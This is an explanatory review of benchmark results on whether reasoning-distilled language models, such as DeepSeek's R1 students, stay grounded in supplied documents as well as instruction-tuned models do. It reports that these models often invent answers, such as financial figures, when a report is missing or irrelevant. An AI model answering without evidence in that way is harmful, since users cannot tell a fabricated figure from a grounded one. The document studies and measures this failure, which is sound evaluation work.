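# Do reasoning-distilled models ground answers in supplied documents as well as instruction-tuned models?

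## What grounding means and how distilled reasoning models are made

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The strongest reasoning models are large and expensive to run, so developers make smaller ones by reasoning distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to reproduce the traces or token-by-token probabilities of a strong model (the teacher). Distilled reasoning models do well at mathematics and programming, which make up most of their training data. Many people also want a small model that can answer questions about a document, such as a contract or a financial report, while keeping to the text they supply. Researchers have tested whether distilled models do this as well as ordinary instruction-tuned models, which learn to follow requests without long traces, and their results conflict. Some of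 the conflict comes from differences in how researchers define success, and some from how developers trained the models.

### One question, four situations

Suppose a user asks for ADDvantage Technologies' fiscal 2018 sales and attaches the company's annual report, which gives the figure as $47.4 million. The upload fails without a warning, so the model receives only the question. The model should tell the user that the file is missing, rather than give a figure such as $52 million in the same tone it would use if it had the report.

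Part of the financial question-answering benchmark in *Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) tests for this failure. The researchers took prompts containing real annual reports, including ADDvantage's, and deleted the report but kept the wording that introduces it. A judge model then rated each reply from 1 to 6. A reply that recognises the document is missing and declines to answer gets at least 4, and 6 if it also suggests uploading the file. A reply that admits the document is missing but then answers from general knowledge gets 3, which is a fail. This strict marking seems right for financial questions, because a caveat does not make an invented sales figure more reliable.

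Grounding means basing an answer on the supplied document, and saying so when the document does not support one. The text that comes with the question is called the context. A model can also answer from parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without any document. According to *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), models fail to memorise many of the facts in their training text, especially rare ones, and their accuracy on a subject tends to rise with the number of training documents about it. A small distributor's sales are a rare fact, so a model without the distributor's report will probably not recall them, though it can easily produce a number of about the right size.

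The failed upload is a case of missing context. If the upload works, the document contains the answer and the model only has to find it, which can still be hard in a report of 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If the user attaches the wrong file, such as a mining company's report, the context is irrelevant, and a grounded reply points out the mismatch. Kamble and colleagues created such cases by randomly pairing questions with other reports and checking by hand that each pair was unrelated. They note that ordinary software can catch an empty upload before the model runs, but not a wrong file.

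Context conflicts with parametric knowledge when the two support different answers. If the model learned the $47.4 million figure in training but the user uploads restated accounts that show $46.1 million, a grounded reply gives $46.1 million.

A model can fail at this in two opposite directions, and Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, define a rate for each. They give every question two contexts: c⁺ contains the evidence, and c⁻ is a minimally edited copy that lacks it. Each reply is correct (C), wrong (W) or an abstention (IDK, for "I don't know"). With y⁺ and y⁻ for the replies to the two contexts, the definitions are:

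- over-answering = P(y⁻ ∈ {C, W})
- over-abstention = P(y⁺ = IDK)
- leakage = P(y⁻ = C)

Leakage differs from the other measures because it counts true answers as errors. A model that replies "$47.4 million" to an empty upload has given the right figure, but the user cannot tell it from an invented one. The choice of test also matters, because a model can avoid all over-answering by declining every question, or all over-abstention by never declining. A benchmark with only answerable questions will therefore favour models that always answer, whatever they would do with an empty upload.

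Researchers also define abstention differently. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts any response that refrains from answering directly, including one that expresses uncertainty, adds caveats or answers only part of the question. A hedged reply could pass under that definition but fail on Kamble and colleagues' six-point scale.

### Recall and trace faithfulness

Grounding is easy to confuse with correct recall. Researchers measure recall with closed-book questions, where the model has no document, and compare it with open-book answers, where it has one. A high open-book score does not prove that the model used the document. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a study of geographic questions, notes that tests that check only the final answer cannot separate a model that used the supplied text from one that ignored it and happened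 to be right. To separate them, a test has to remove or change the document.

"Chain-of-thought faithfulness" is different again. It refers to whether a reasoning trace reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers test this by cutting a trace short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with filler or paraphrasing it, and then checking whether the answer changes. Other measures look for the model's internal reliance on the steps. The two approaches are called "contextual" and "parametric" faithfulness, although neither involves a user's document. They also pick out mostly different cases. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), the twenty cases that shifted most on the parametric measure had at most three in common with the top twenty on any one contextual test.

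A reply that correctly copies $47.4 million from the report is grounded, even if the model's trace had no influence on the answer. If the model ignores the report, its reply is not grounded, even if the trace accurately records the decision to do so.

### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

Many of the direct comparisons use one family of student models, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with their teacher, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek described the training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

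The training set has 804,745 examples, each a prompt with a full response. About 600,000 are reasoning examples. To make them, DeepSeek gave problems to a partly trained version of R1, sampled several responses to each and kept only the correct ones. It also discarded responses whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. The other 200,000 or so cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and many came from the training data of DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier non-reasoning model.

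The set contains 395,285 mathematics examples, 211,129 code examples, about 20,500 science and logic examples, and 177,812 general examples. The general examples are short, averaging 1,420 tokens compared with 6,094 for mathematics, so they make up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the text.

DeepSeek does not list question answering over a supplied document among these tasks, though the general examples may include some. DeepSeek also kept a reasoning example only if its response matched a known answer, so few of the remaining traces can have ended with the conclusion that the question has no answer.

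DeepSeek then trained each student by supervised fine-tuning for 2 to 3 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the data. For a prompt x and a target response y, this procedure adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

It makes each token of the target text more probable, given everything before it. The student only imitates this text and never writes its own replies during training, so it never gets a low score for inventing an answer. (In on-policy distillation, a different method, the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct it.) DeepSeek expected that reinforcement learning would improve the students substantially, but left it out to show what distillation could do by itself.

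An instruction-tuned model usually goes through more training than this. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes the process for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Instruct models, the usual counterparts of the Qwen-based students. Alibaba began with supervised fine-tuning on over a million examples. It then used direct preference optimisation on about 150,000 pairs, each containing a good and a bad response to the same prompt, to make the good response more probable relative to the bad one. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight responses to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and training favoured the higher-scoring ones. The reward model's training data were labelled using written criteria. The criterion for truthfulness was that responses should be "faithfully reflecting the provided context" and should contain only information supported by the given data. This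 is close to a definition of grounding, and the Qwen-based students did not go through this reinforcement learning stage.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained its models to answer questions about documents. An earlier Llama model generated questions and answers about 8,000-token chunks of long documents, and Meta trained the new model on them with the whole document in the prompt. Such long-context examples made up 0.1% of the training mix. Meta also collected human annotations for tasks on uploaded files, including PDFs and spreadsheets.

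After training on the same 800,000 examples as its distilled students, DeepSeek-R1 went through another round of reinforcement learning that they did not, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as for correct reasoning. Its score on IF-Eval, a test of following format instructions, rose from 78.1 to 83.3. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers by quality, it rose from 62.1 to 87.6. On FRAMES, which requires answers drawn from long documents, it rose only from 81.9 to 82.5. The extra stage seems to have helped a lot with following instructions and little with answering from long documents, at least in a model of that size. None of these tests measures whether a model declines to answer when it should.

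### What a matched pair can show

The natural way to study distillation is to compare a distilled model with an instruction-tuned model built from the same base model or checkpoint. Such a matched pair removes most differences in size, architecture and pretraining data. The remaining differences depend on which model the distilled model, or student, was trained from. DeepSeek trained most of its students from base models, which have been pretrained to predict the next token but not trained to follow requests.

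| Distilled model | Starting checkpoint | Type of checkpoint | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | base, specialised for mathematics | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | base, specialised for mathematics | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | base | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | base | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
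| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | base | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Let g be a model's score on some grounding test, T the instruction tuning and R the reasoning distillation. For the Llama 70B pair, the difference in scores is

g(base + T + R) − g(base + T),

which is the effect of adding distillation to a model that already had instruction tuning. For the Qwen 32B pair the difference is

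g(base + R) − g(base + T) = [g(base + R) − g(base)] − [g(base + T) − g(base)],

the effect of distillation minus the effect of instruction tuning. Suppose the student scores 0.4 lower. Distillation may have damaged its grounding. Or distillation may have done nothing, while instruction tuning gave the other model 0.4 that the student never received. Any mixture of the two fits the data equally well. (The student did get some instruction tuning, in the form of the general examples, so T here means the fuller process.)

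A score for the base model would help to separate these effects. Kirichenko and colleagues made a similar comparison for abstention, between the Llama 3.1 8B base model and successive checkpoints of Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training series. Post-training generally increased the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, so a student that skipped most of that training might abstain less for this reason alone. This explanation fits less well for questions whose context lacks key details, the category closest to grounding, because post-training brought little improvement there. Alibaba and Meta use different recipes from Tülu's, so the result doesn't show how much their tuning contributed.

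The finance scores of Kamble and colleagues suggest that the starting point matters. The grounding gap (on a scale from 0 to 1) is 0.33 to 0.40 in the three pairs whose student began from a base model and 0.07 in the Llama 70B pair. However, the 0.07 gap may understate the effect of distillation. The Llama 70B student is the largest of the six, and DeepSeek trained it at the lowest learning rate, so its weights may have moved less than those of the others. Even a large gap would not show that the reasoning traces caused it, because any further fine-tuning can overwrite some of what a model learned before.

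The two smallest Qwen students began from mathematics models, so comparing the 7B student with the general Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also introduces a difference in base model.

Cleaner pairs exist outside the DeepSeek family. Kirichenko and colleagues used the Llama 70B pair and s1.1-32B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Both distilled models therefore had full instruction tuning before they were trained to write long reasoning traces.

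Newer models such as Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 allow a different kind of control because they have a thinking mode, a setting that makes the model write a trace before it answers. Zhang and colleagues ran the same weights with the setting on and off, so the training history is identical in both runs, which no matched pair can achieve. This comparison isolates the effect of switching the trace on, but it cannot show what distillation did to the weights, since both runs share them.

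## A finance test with missing and irrelevant documents

Kamble and colleagues at Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses, published their finance benchmark, FailSafeQA, in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1 and the models distilled from it. They tested 24 models, including R1, four of the distilled models and the instruction-tuned counterpart of each. In all four pairs the distilled model scored lower on grounding, and three of the gaps are far too large to be chance. It is harder to say how much of the gaps comes from distillation and how much from the way the researchers ran the test.

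### How FailSafeQA works

The researchers took annual reports that US companies filed in 1998, 1999, 2017 and 2018 and cut each one to about 25,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, wrote a conversation between a user and an assistant about each report. From each conversation, the researchers kept the best question that could stand on its own. A smaller model then extracted passages to support each answer, and the researchers dropped any question whose passages did not support the answer. This left 220 questions. About 83% ask for information from the report, and the rest ask for writing, such as a blog post.

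Each question comes in seven versions. Five of them have an answer in the supplied text:

- the original question with the clean report
- a misspelled question
- an incomplete question, cut down to the key terms someone might type into a search engine
- an "out-of-domain" question in everyday language, so that "What is the primary reason for the revenue increase in 2017?" becomes "Why did the company make more money in 2017?"
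- the original question with a report containing simulated scanning errors, at a rate of up to 10% of characters

In the last two versions, the supplied text doesn't contain the answer, because the report is missing in one and irrelevant in the other.

A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rates each reply from 1 to 6 using the rating criteria, a reference answer and the supporting passages. For the five answerable versions, a reply with the same information as the reference gets 5, and one that adds relevant facts from the report gets 6. A reply with minor omissions but no errors gets 4, and one with inaccuracies gets 3 or less. For the two unanswerable versions, only a reply that declines can reach 4. A reply that answers anyway but notes some uncertainty gets 2, and one that answers without acknowledging the problem gets 1.

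The researchers then turn each rating into a pass or a fail. Let c(i, j) be 1 if the reply to version j of question i has a rating of at least 4, and 0 otherwise. With n = 220 questions, Robustness is

R = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ c(i, j),

where j runs over the five answerable versions. Because of the minimum, a model gets credit for a question only if it passes all five. A model that passes 95% of the replies in each version could therefore have a Robustness anywhere from 0.75, if its failures all fall on different questions, to 0.95, if they all fall on the same ones.

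Context Grounding is a plain average over the 440 replies to the two unanswerable versions:

G = (1/2n) Σᵢ [c(i, missing) + c(i, irrelevant)].

A third score, Compliance, combines the two in the way that the F-score combines precision and recall:

Compliance = (1 + β²)RG / (β²G + R).

A β below 1 gives more weight to grounding, and the researchers set it to 0.5. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B has R = 0.89 and G = 0.38, so its Compliance is

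1.25 × 0.89 × 0.38 / (0.25 × 0.38 + 0.89) = 0.423 / 0.985 = 0.43.

With β = 0.5, the formula equals 1 / (0.2/R + 0.8/G), a weighted harmonic mean that weights grounding four times as heavily as robustness. If this student had perfect robustness, its Compliance would still round to 0.43. If its grounding matched its instruction-tuned counterpart's 0.45, its Compliance would be 0.50. Compliance therefore adds little information beyond the grounding score when grounding is low, and the two components are more useful separately.

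### The four matched pairs

| Pair | Grounding, distilled | Grounding, instruction-tuned | Robustness, distilled | Robustness, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Llama 70B | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The instruction-tuned models are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

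The distilled models lead on robustness in only two pairs, and the 0.01 lead in the Qwen 32B pair amounts to about two questions. On the original questions with clean reports, the three larger distilled models pass 95% or 96% of the time, as do their instruction-tuned counterparts. These distilled models find answers in a long report about as well as the instruction-tuned models, and differ mainly when the report contains no answer. The 8B distilled model is weaker throughout, passing 83% of the clean questions against 91% for its counterpart.

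The grounding scores look different once the missing and irrelevant reports are apart:

| Pair | Missing, distilled | Missing, instruction-tuned | Irrelevant, distilled | Irrelevant, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Llama 70B | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the Llama 70B pair, both models decline to answer for half of the irrelevant reports, so the whole difference between them comes from missing reports. A company choosing between these two models could remove the distilled model's disadvantage by using ordinary software to check for an empty upload before sending the prompt. That check would not be enough for the other three pairs, which still differ by 0.26 to 0.35 on irrelevant reports.

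Nearly all 24 models do worse when the report is missing than when it is irrelevant, but the drop is especially large for the 14B and 32B students, at 0.28 and 0.30. One possible reason is that a model can compare a report about the wrong company with the question. With an empty upload, the prompt is just a short question, similar to the mathematics and code problems that make up most of the students' training data, and nearly all of those problems have an answer. Nobody has tested this explanation on FailSafeQA.

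In the Llama 8B pair, the student scores 0.30 for grounding on requests for information, against 0.70 for its counterpart, but the two are almost level on requests for a piece of writing, at 0.25 and 0.27. The instruction-tuned model declines to state a figure without the report, but it usually writes a blog post without it. The other students score below their counterparts on both kinds of request. The set has only about 37 writing requests, so the scores on those are rough.

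Kamble and colleagues call the failures fabrication and say that reasoning models fabricate in 41% to 70% of cases. Those figures are 1 − G for the best and worst reasoning models, so they also include replies that admit the report is missing and then offer general knowledge. With the pass mark at 4, a model that invents a sales figure without comment is counted the same as one that labels its figure as a guess, a difference that a user would want to know about.

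The failures are also weak evidence about parametric knowledge. A question such as the one about the revenue increase in 2017 names no company, so a model without the report cannot answer it from memory. If it answers anyway, it has to invent a plausible reason, such as higher demand. FailSafeQA measures how readily a model answers without evidence, whether or not it has anything relevant in memory.

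### Is there a trade-off between robustness and grounding?

The researchers introduced Compliance because they saw a trade-off in which models that cope well with damaged questions seemed to decline to answer less often when they should. Their main examples are OpenAI's o3-mini, which has the highest robustness (0.90) but a grounding score of only 0.59, and the Llama 70B student, which has the second-highest robustness and the largest imbalance between the two scores. They present a negative correlation between robustness and grounding as a hypothesis that needs more research.

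The paper's table does not support this claim. Across the 24 models, the published robustness and grounding scores correlate at about +0.38. Part of this correlation comes from weak models that do badly at both, such as Microsoft's small Phi-3 models. Among the 17 models with a robustness of at least 0.80, the correlation is about 0.06, so there is no visible relation. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scores 0.85 for robustness and 0.79 for grounding, which shows that a model can do fairly well at both.

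Grounding and robustness must trade off at the extremes, since a model that always answers has zero grounding and one that always declines has zero robustness. Prompting a single model to be more cautious might also raise its grounding and lower its robustness. But FailSafeQA has only one result per model, and differences between models reflect ability as well as caution.

Among the matched pairs, only the Llama 70B pair seems to show distillation trading grounding for robustness, with the distilled model scoring 0.07 lower on grounding and 0.07 higher on robustness. The 8B and 14B distilled models score lower on both, and the 32B model scores 0.40 lower on grounding with almost no gain in robustness.

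Waseem Alshikh, Writer's chief technology officer and an author of the benchmark, drew a different conclusion from the same table. In *Building Trust in Enterprise AI*, Alshikh (2025) agreed with a listener that "smaller is better" for grounding and said the larger thinking models were 50% to 60% behind. That gap roughly fits three of the pairs, in which the student scores 49% to 54% below its counterpart, but in the Llama 70B pair the student scores only 16% below. The claim that smaller is better fits Meta's instruction-tuned models, where Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.65 and Llama 3.1 70B scores 0.47, but not the DeepSeek students, where the smallest scores worst, or the Qwen2.5 models, where the 32B version scores best.

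### The DeepSeek and OpenAI families

Kamble and colleagues treat the reasoning models as one group. Two patterns in their table of scores suggest that the group is too broad, but these are interpretations that the researchers did not set out to test.

First, the students score close to their teacher. R1 has a grounding score of 0.37, and the four students range from 0.30 to 0.39, whatever their size or base model. Their counterparts vary much more, from 0.45 to 0.79. The three larger students are also within 5 points of R1 on both parts of the score. R1 passes on 22% of missing reports and 51% of irrelevant ones.

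This would fit the students having learned R1's tendency to answer along with its style of reasoning. But R1 was trained on the same 800,000 examples before its last round of reinforcement learning, so the cause could be something in those examples, such as the scarcity of questions without an answer. The two explanations are hard to separate because R1's partly trained predecessor wrote most of the examples. Even after that last round, R1 did no better than its students on this test.

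The gap is smallest for the Llama 70B student because Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scores only 0.45, the lowest of the four instruction-tuned models. The small gap does not show that starting from an instruction-tuned model protected the student's grounding, since the student scores 0.38, practically the same as the 32B student, which began from a base model.

The second pattern runs against any simple claim that training a model to reason harms its grounding. Among OpenAI's models, the two reasoning models do better than GPT-4o, the ordinary chat model:

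| Model | Missing | Irrelevant | Grounding | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| o1 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| o3-mini | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

These are not matched pairs, since OpenAI has not said how the models relate to one another, and a difference in safety training or base model could explain the result. The result is still a counterexample to the claim that writing out a long trace is enough to make a model answer without evidence, because o1 and o3-mini did no worse than GPT-4o. The order is not stable across tests. On the grounding part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, published in December 2025, OpenAI's o3 scores 36.2, below the 45.6 of GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, while the newer GPT-5 scores 69.6.

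R1's own results vary even more between tests. It declined to answer in 94% of cases with irrelevant passages in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), which used short general-knowledge questions, compared with 51% on FailSafeQA. Something in the test set-up may explain this difference.

### Problems with the design

Sampling error matters for only one of the four grounding gaps. If the 440 replies from each model were independent, the standard error of the difference in the Llama 70B pair would be

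√(0.38 × 0.62/440 + 0.45 × 0.55/440) ≈ 0.033.

The 95% interval for the 0.07 gap then runs from about 0.005 to 0.135, so it only just excludes zero. The replies are not independent, however. Each question appears twice, once with a missing report and once with an irrelevant one, which probably widens the interval. Both models also answered the same questions, which probably narrows it. Correcting for these effects would require reply-by-reply scores, not just the published averages. The gap on missing reports alone is 0.13, give or take 0.09, which looks firmer, but if it is singled out after seeing the table, it is probably partly luck. In the other three pairs, the gap is at least ten times the standard error.

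The output limit is a more serious worry. The researchers allowed 2,048 new tokens per reply wherever they could, and a distilled model has to fit both its trace and its answer within that limit. If it runs out of tokens during the trace, it cannot decline to answer. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026), a later test of small open models on company filings, set a much higher limit of 8,192 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B in thinking mode still reached it on 180 of 1,000 questions and produced no usable answer on 88 of those. Its accuracy fell from 82.7% without the trace to 74.6% with it. On the answerable questions that it finished within the limit, accuracy was slightly higher with the trace, at 85.1% against 84.4%, so the limit accounts for the loss.

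The limit may well have lowered the students' FailSafeQA scores somewhat, but it is unlikely to have produced most of the gap. When the report is missing, the 14B student passes 21% of the time and its counterpart 61%. To explain that difference, the limit would have to cut off at least 40% of the student's replies, all of which would otherwise have ended in a refusal. But the same student passes 95% of the clean answerable questions under the same limit, so at most 5% of those replies can have failed for any reason. It would be odd for traces to run out eight times as often when there is no report to read. However, the judge may have passed some unfinished replies whose trace already contained the right figure, which would weaken this argument.

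Kamble and colleagues also do not say whether they removed the reasoning traces before judging. Suppose a student model's trace guesses at the company's revenue, but its final answer says that the report is missing. A judge given only the final answer should score it at least 4. A judge given the trace as well might decide that the model attempted an answer, and score it 2 or 3. Leaving the traces in could also distort the comparison between families. OpenAI's interface returns the final answer without the raw trace, so the DeepSeek models would have faced a harder test than o1 and o3-mini. Scores on the clean questions do little to rule this out, because a trace that reaches the right figure would not lower the score there.

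The ratings carry some uncertainty because they come from a single judge model, and the researchers report no comparison with human ratings. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, belongs to the same family as the Qwen2.5 Instruct models tested, so it might favour their style of refusal. Such a bias cannot be the main explanation for the gap, because the gap is as large in the Llama 8B pair, which includes no Qwen model, as in the two Qwen pairs. The judge also gave its own replies a grounding score of 0.64, lower than the scores of four smaller Qwen2.5 models.

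The paper also includes the prompts for writing the questions, filtering them and judging the replies, but not the one given to the 24 models, so it is unclear what they were supposed to do. If they were told to use only the attached report, any answer from general knowledge is a failure to follow instructions. Without that rule, a reply like "I can't see the report, but companies of this kind usually grow through acquisitions" is a reasonable attempt to help, yet it still gets a 3. The comparison within each pair is still fair in one sense, since both models presumably had the same prompt. But the result might describe the models' default behavior, which one more sentence in the prompt might change.

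Finally, Writer has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its finance model, Palmyra-Fin-128k-Instruct, ranks first for both grounding (0.80) and Compliance (0.81). Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is just behind, at 0.79 and 0.80, and these differences are well within sampling error. The researchers chose the Compliance formula after seeing the results, and the order of the top two depends on β. With equal weights (β = 1), Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct would lead by less than 0.01, based on the rounded scores. Alshikh used the results to argue that Writer should keep building specialised models, an argument that looks stronger if general reasoning models do badly.

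None of this gives a specific reason to distrust the results for the four pairs, which include no Writer model, and the company has published the data. Writer's announcement of the benchmark, *Expecting the unexpected* (2025), even understated how often thinking models fabricate. It put the rate at "as many as 41%", but that is the rate for o3-mini, the best of them, and the paper reports 70% for the worst.

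### Later finance tests

FailSafeQA tested models from 2024 and the first weeks of 2025, and later work has only partly updated it. *FinTrust* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reused its questions in a larger benchmark and tested eleven models, most of them newer. These included R1 and several other reasoning models but none of the distilled DeepSeek models, so FinTrust cannot confirm or overturn the results for the pairs.

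They also built a separate test of 1,000 unanswerable questions, by taking finance problems and deleting all the relevant numbers from the text. The model has to output a number if it thinks the question has an answer and "None" otherwise. It also reports whether it is certain. The share of questions on which each model gave a number anyway, whether certain or not, was:

| Model | Type | Answered an unanswerable question |
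|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | non-reasoning | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 22.7% |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 21.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | non-reasoning | 31.6% |
| DianJin-R1 | reasoning, 7B, finance | 25.3% |
| Fin-R1 | reasoning, 7B, finance | 28.7% |

R1 performs about as well as DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's reasoning model again does better than its chat model. The two small finance models both come from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and would have made good matched pairs with it, but Hu and colleagues did not run that model.

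R1 declined to answer about 77% of these questions but only 37% of the unanswerable prompts in FailSafeQA. The tests differ in several ways, including text length. The most notable difference is that the later test offers "None" as a permitted answer, which indicates from the start that some questions may have no answer and gives the model a way to say so.

Nandula's results support the same conclusion. The benchmark has 1,000 questions on the filings of 45 US companies, each with three pages of text, and in 125 of them the pages lack the requested figure. The prompt allows the answer "not found". With thinking mode turned off in the models that allowed it, ten small models gave this answer on 77.6% to 100% of the 125 questions. The newer models tend to do well, and Qwen3.5-9B, from February 2026, was right on 124. But Llama-3.1-8B, from July 2024, was right on 88%, while on FailSafeQA it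 declined on 67% of irrelevant reports. Since the model is the same, its higher score must come from the test. These figures don't measure the effect of distillation, because the benchmark includes no DeepSeek student and the published abstention counts do not cover thinking mode.

Changing the prompt does not help every model equally. The software company JurisTech (2026) rated eight leading models on how well they recognised missing financial information, first with a neutral prompt and then with one that asked for truthfulness. Three models improved, three stayed the same and two got worse. This is weak evidence, since a vendor ran the test and published verbal ratings such as "Good" and "Bad", but it suggests that a better prompt might not bring the distilled models up to the level of their counterparts. The FailSafeQA questions are public, so researchers could test this by rerunning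 the four pairs with "not found" as a permitted answer, a longer output limit and a judge that sees only the final reply.

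## Tests of declining to answer when information is insufficient

FailSafeQA covers only annual reports, and three of its four distilled models started from base models, so some of their deficit may come from a lack of instruction tuning. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta published in June 2025, avoids the second problem because both of its distilled models started from an instruction-tuned model. Both declined to answer unanswerable questions far less often than the model they started from. RefusalBench, released in October 2025, seems to show the opposite, because DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on the harder of its two question sets. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each benchmark counts as a correct refusal.

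### How AbstentionBench scores a reply

Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 published datasets, kept 17 in which at least some questions call for abstention, and made three more from well-known mathematics and science tests. They sorted the questions that call for abstention into six kinds:

- answer unknown, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics
- false premise, such as when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*
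- stale, where the answer may have changed since the model's training
- subjective
- underspecified intent, such as "when is the last time we missed the ncaa tournament?", which names no team
- underspecified context, where the text that comes with the question lacks a detail needed to answer it

Only the subsets with underspecified context test grounding directly. They make up 12 of the 30 subsets the paper lists, so an average over the whole benchmark mixes grounding with other skills, such as noticing when a question wrongly attributes a Mark Twain novel to Orwell.

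The AbstentionBench paper describes the benchmark as having over 35,000 unanswerable questions, but that figure appears to include answerable ones. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) used AbstentionBench to evaluate a training method, with the same cap of 3,500 items per subset, and counted 35,935 answerable and unanswerable examples in total.

The main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines to answer. It equals one minus the over-answering rate. To catch models that decline too readily, Kirichenko and colleagues also calculated precision, the share of a model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. Precision was close to 1 for most models on most datasets, so they focused on recall.

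The maintainers of Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests that the UK government hosts, re-ran a version of the benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, using up to 100 questions per dataset. They found a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.54, which means that nearly half of the model's abstentions were on answerable questions. If instruction-tuned models hedge this often, general caution could explain part of any lead they have in recall. It probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

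A judge model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, decides whether each reply is an abstention. The researchers labelled 300 replies by hand, used half to develop the judge and tested it on the rest, where it agreed with the human label 88% of the time. (*TIAR* (2026), another paper on training models to abstain, gives 82.3% for the same judge, but the benchmark's own table has 88%.) It caught 83% of the real abstentions, and its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of the other replies. If a model truly abstains at a rate p, the judge will report roughly

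0.83p + 0.09(1 − p) = 0.09 + 0.74p.

A true difference of 0.27 between two models would therefore show up as 0.20. Errors that are equally common for both models shrink the measured gap, so they cannot have created it. The error rates may differ, though, since the hand-labelled replies came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a distilled reasoning model.

### The two matched pairs

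| Model | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| s1.1-32B | 0.43 | 0.80 |

Abstention recall falls by 0.20 in the Llama pair and 0.28 in the Qwen pair, an average of 0.24. The paper reports this as a 24% drop, but it is a drop of 24 percentage points. The relative drops are about 30% for the Llama pair and 39% for the Qwen pair.

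The Llama pair had the small gap of 0.07 on FailSafeQA, so its larger drop here is evidence that starting from an instruction-tuned model did little to prevent the loss. To show that the long traces caused the drop, researchers would also need a third model, fine-tuned for as long on the same problems but with short answers.

Model size does not explain the low scores either. Llama 3.1 Instruct has a recall of 0.66 at 8 billion parameters, 0.64 at 70 billion and 0.68 at 405 billion. The 70B distilled model has the highest accuracy of all 20 models, but its recall of 0.46 is below OLMo 7B Instruct's 0.54. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 has a recall of 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69, so whatever lowered recall in the two distilled models did not have the same effect on o1.

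The test procedure removes two of the doubts about FailSafeQA. Each distilled model had about 4,000 tokens for its trace. Once it finished the trace or reached the limit, it had another 4,000 for its answer, so a long trace could not use up the space for a refusal. The researchers gave the judge only the final answer, except when testing the effect of including the trace.

However, part of the drop could come from the cue used to stop the models from reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues added "Final Answer:" before s1.1's reply and used a similar cue for the DeepSeek student, while the instruction-tuned models answered without one. AbstentionBench counts a caveat or an expression of doubt as abstention, and a model that has to continue from "Final Answer:" is probably less likely to add a caveat than one that can begin its reply as it likes. They repeated one experiment on the DeepSeek student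 without the cue, but they mainly report that the model was harder to stop.

### Questions that come with a document

Four of the datasets closely resemble a user asking about a supplied document. The recall figures below come from the Inspect Evals run of Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction-tuned model, and are rough because the run used at most 100 questions from each dataset.

| Dataset | What the model normally receives | Why some questions have no answer | Recall, Llama 3.1 8B |
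|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | a short passage | the passage does not contain the answer | 0.76 |
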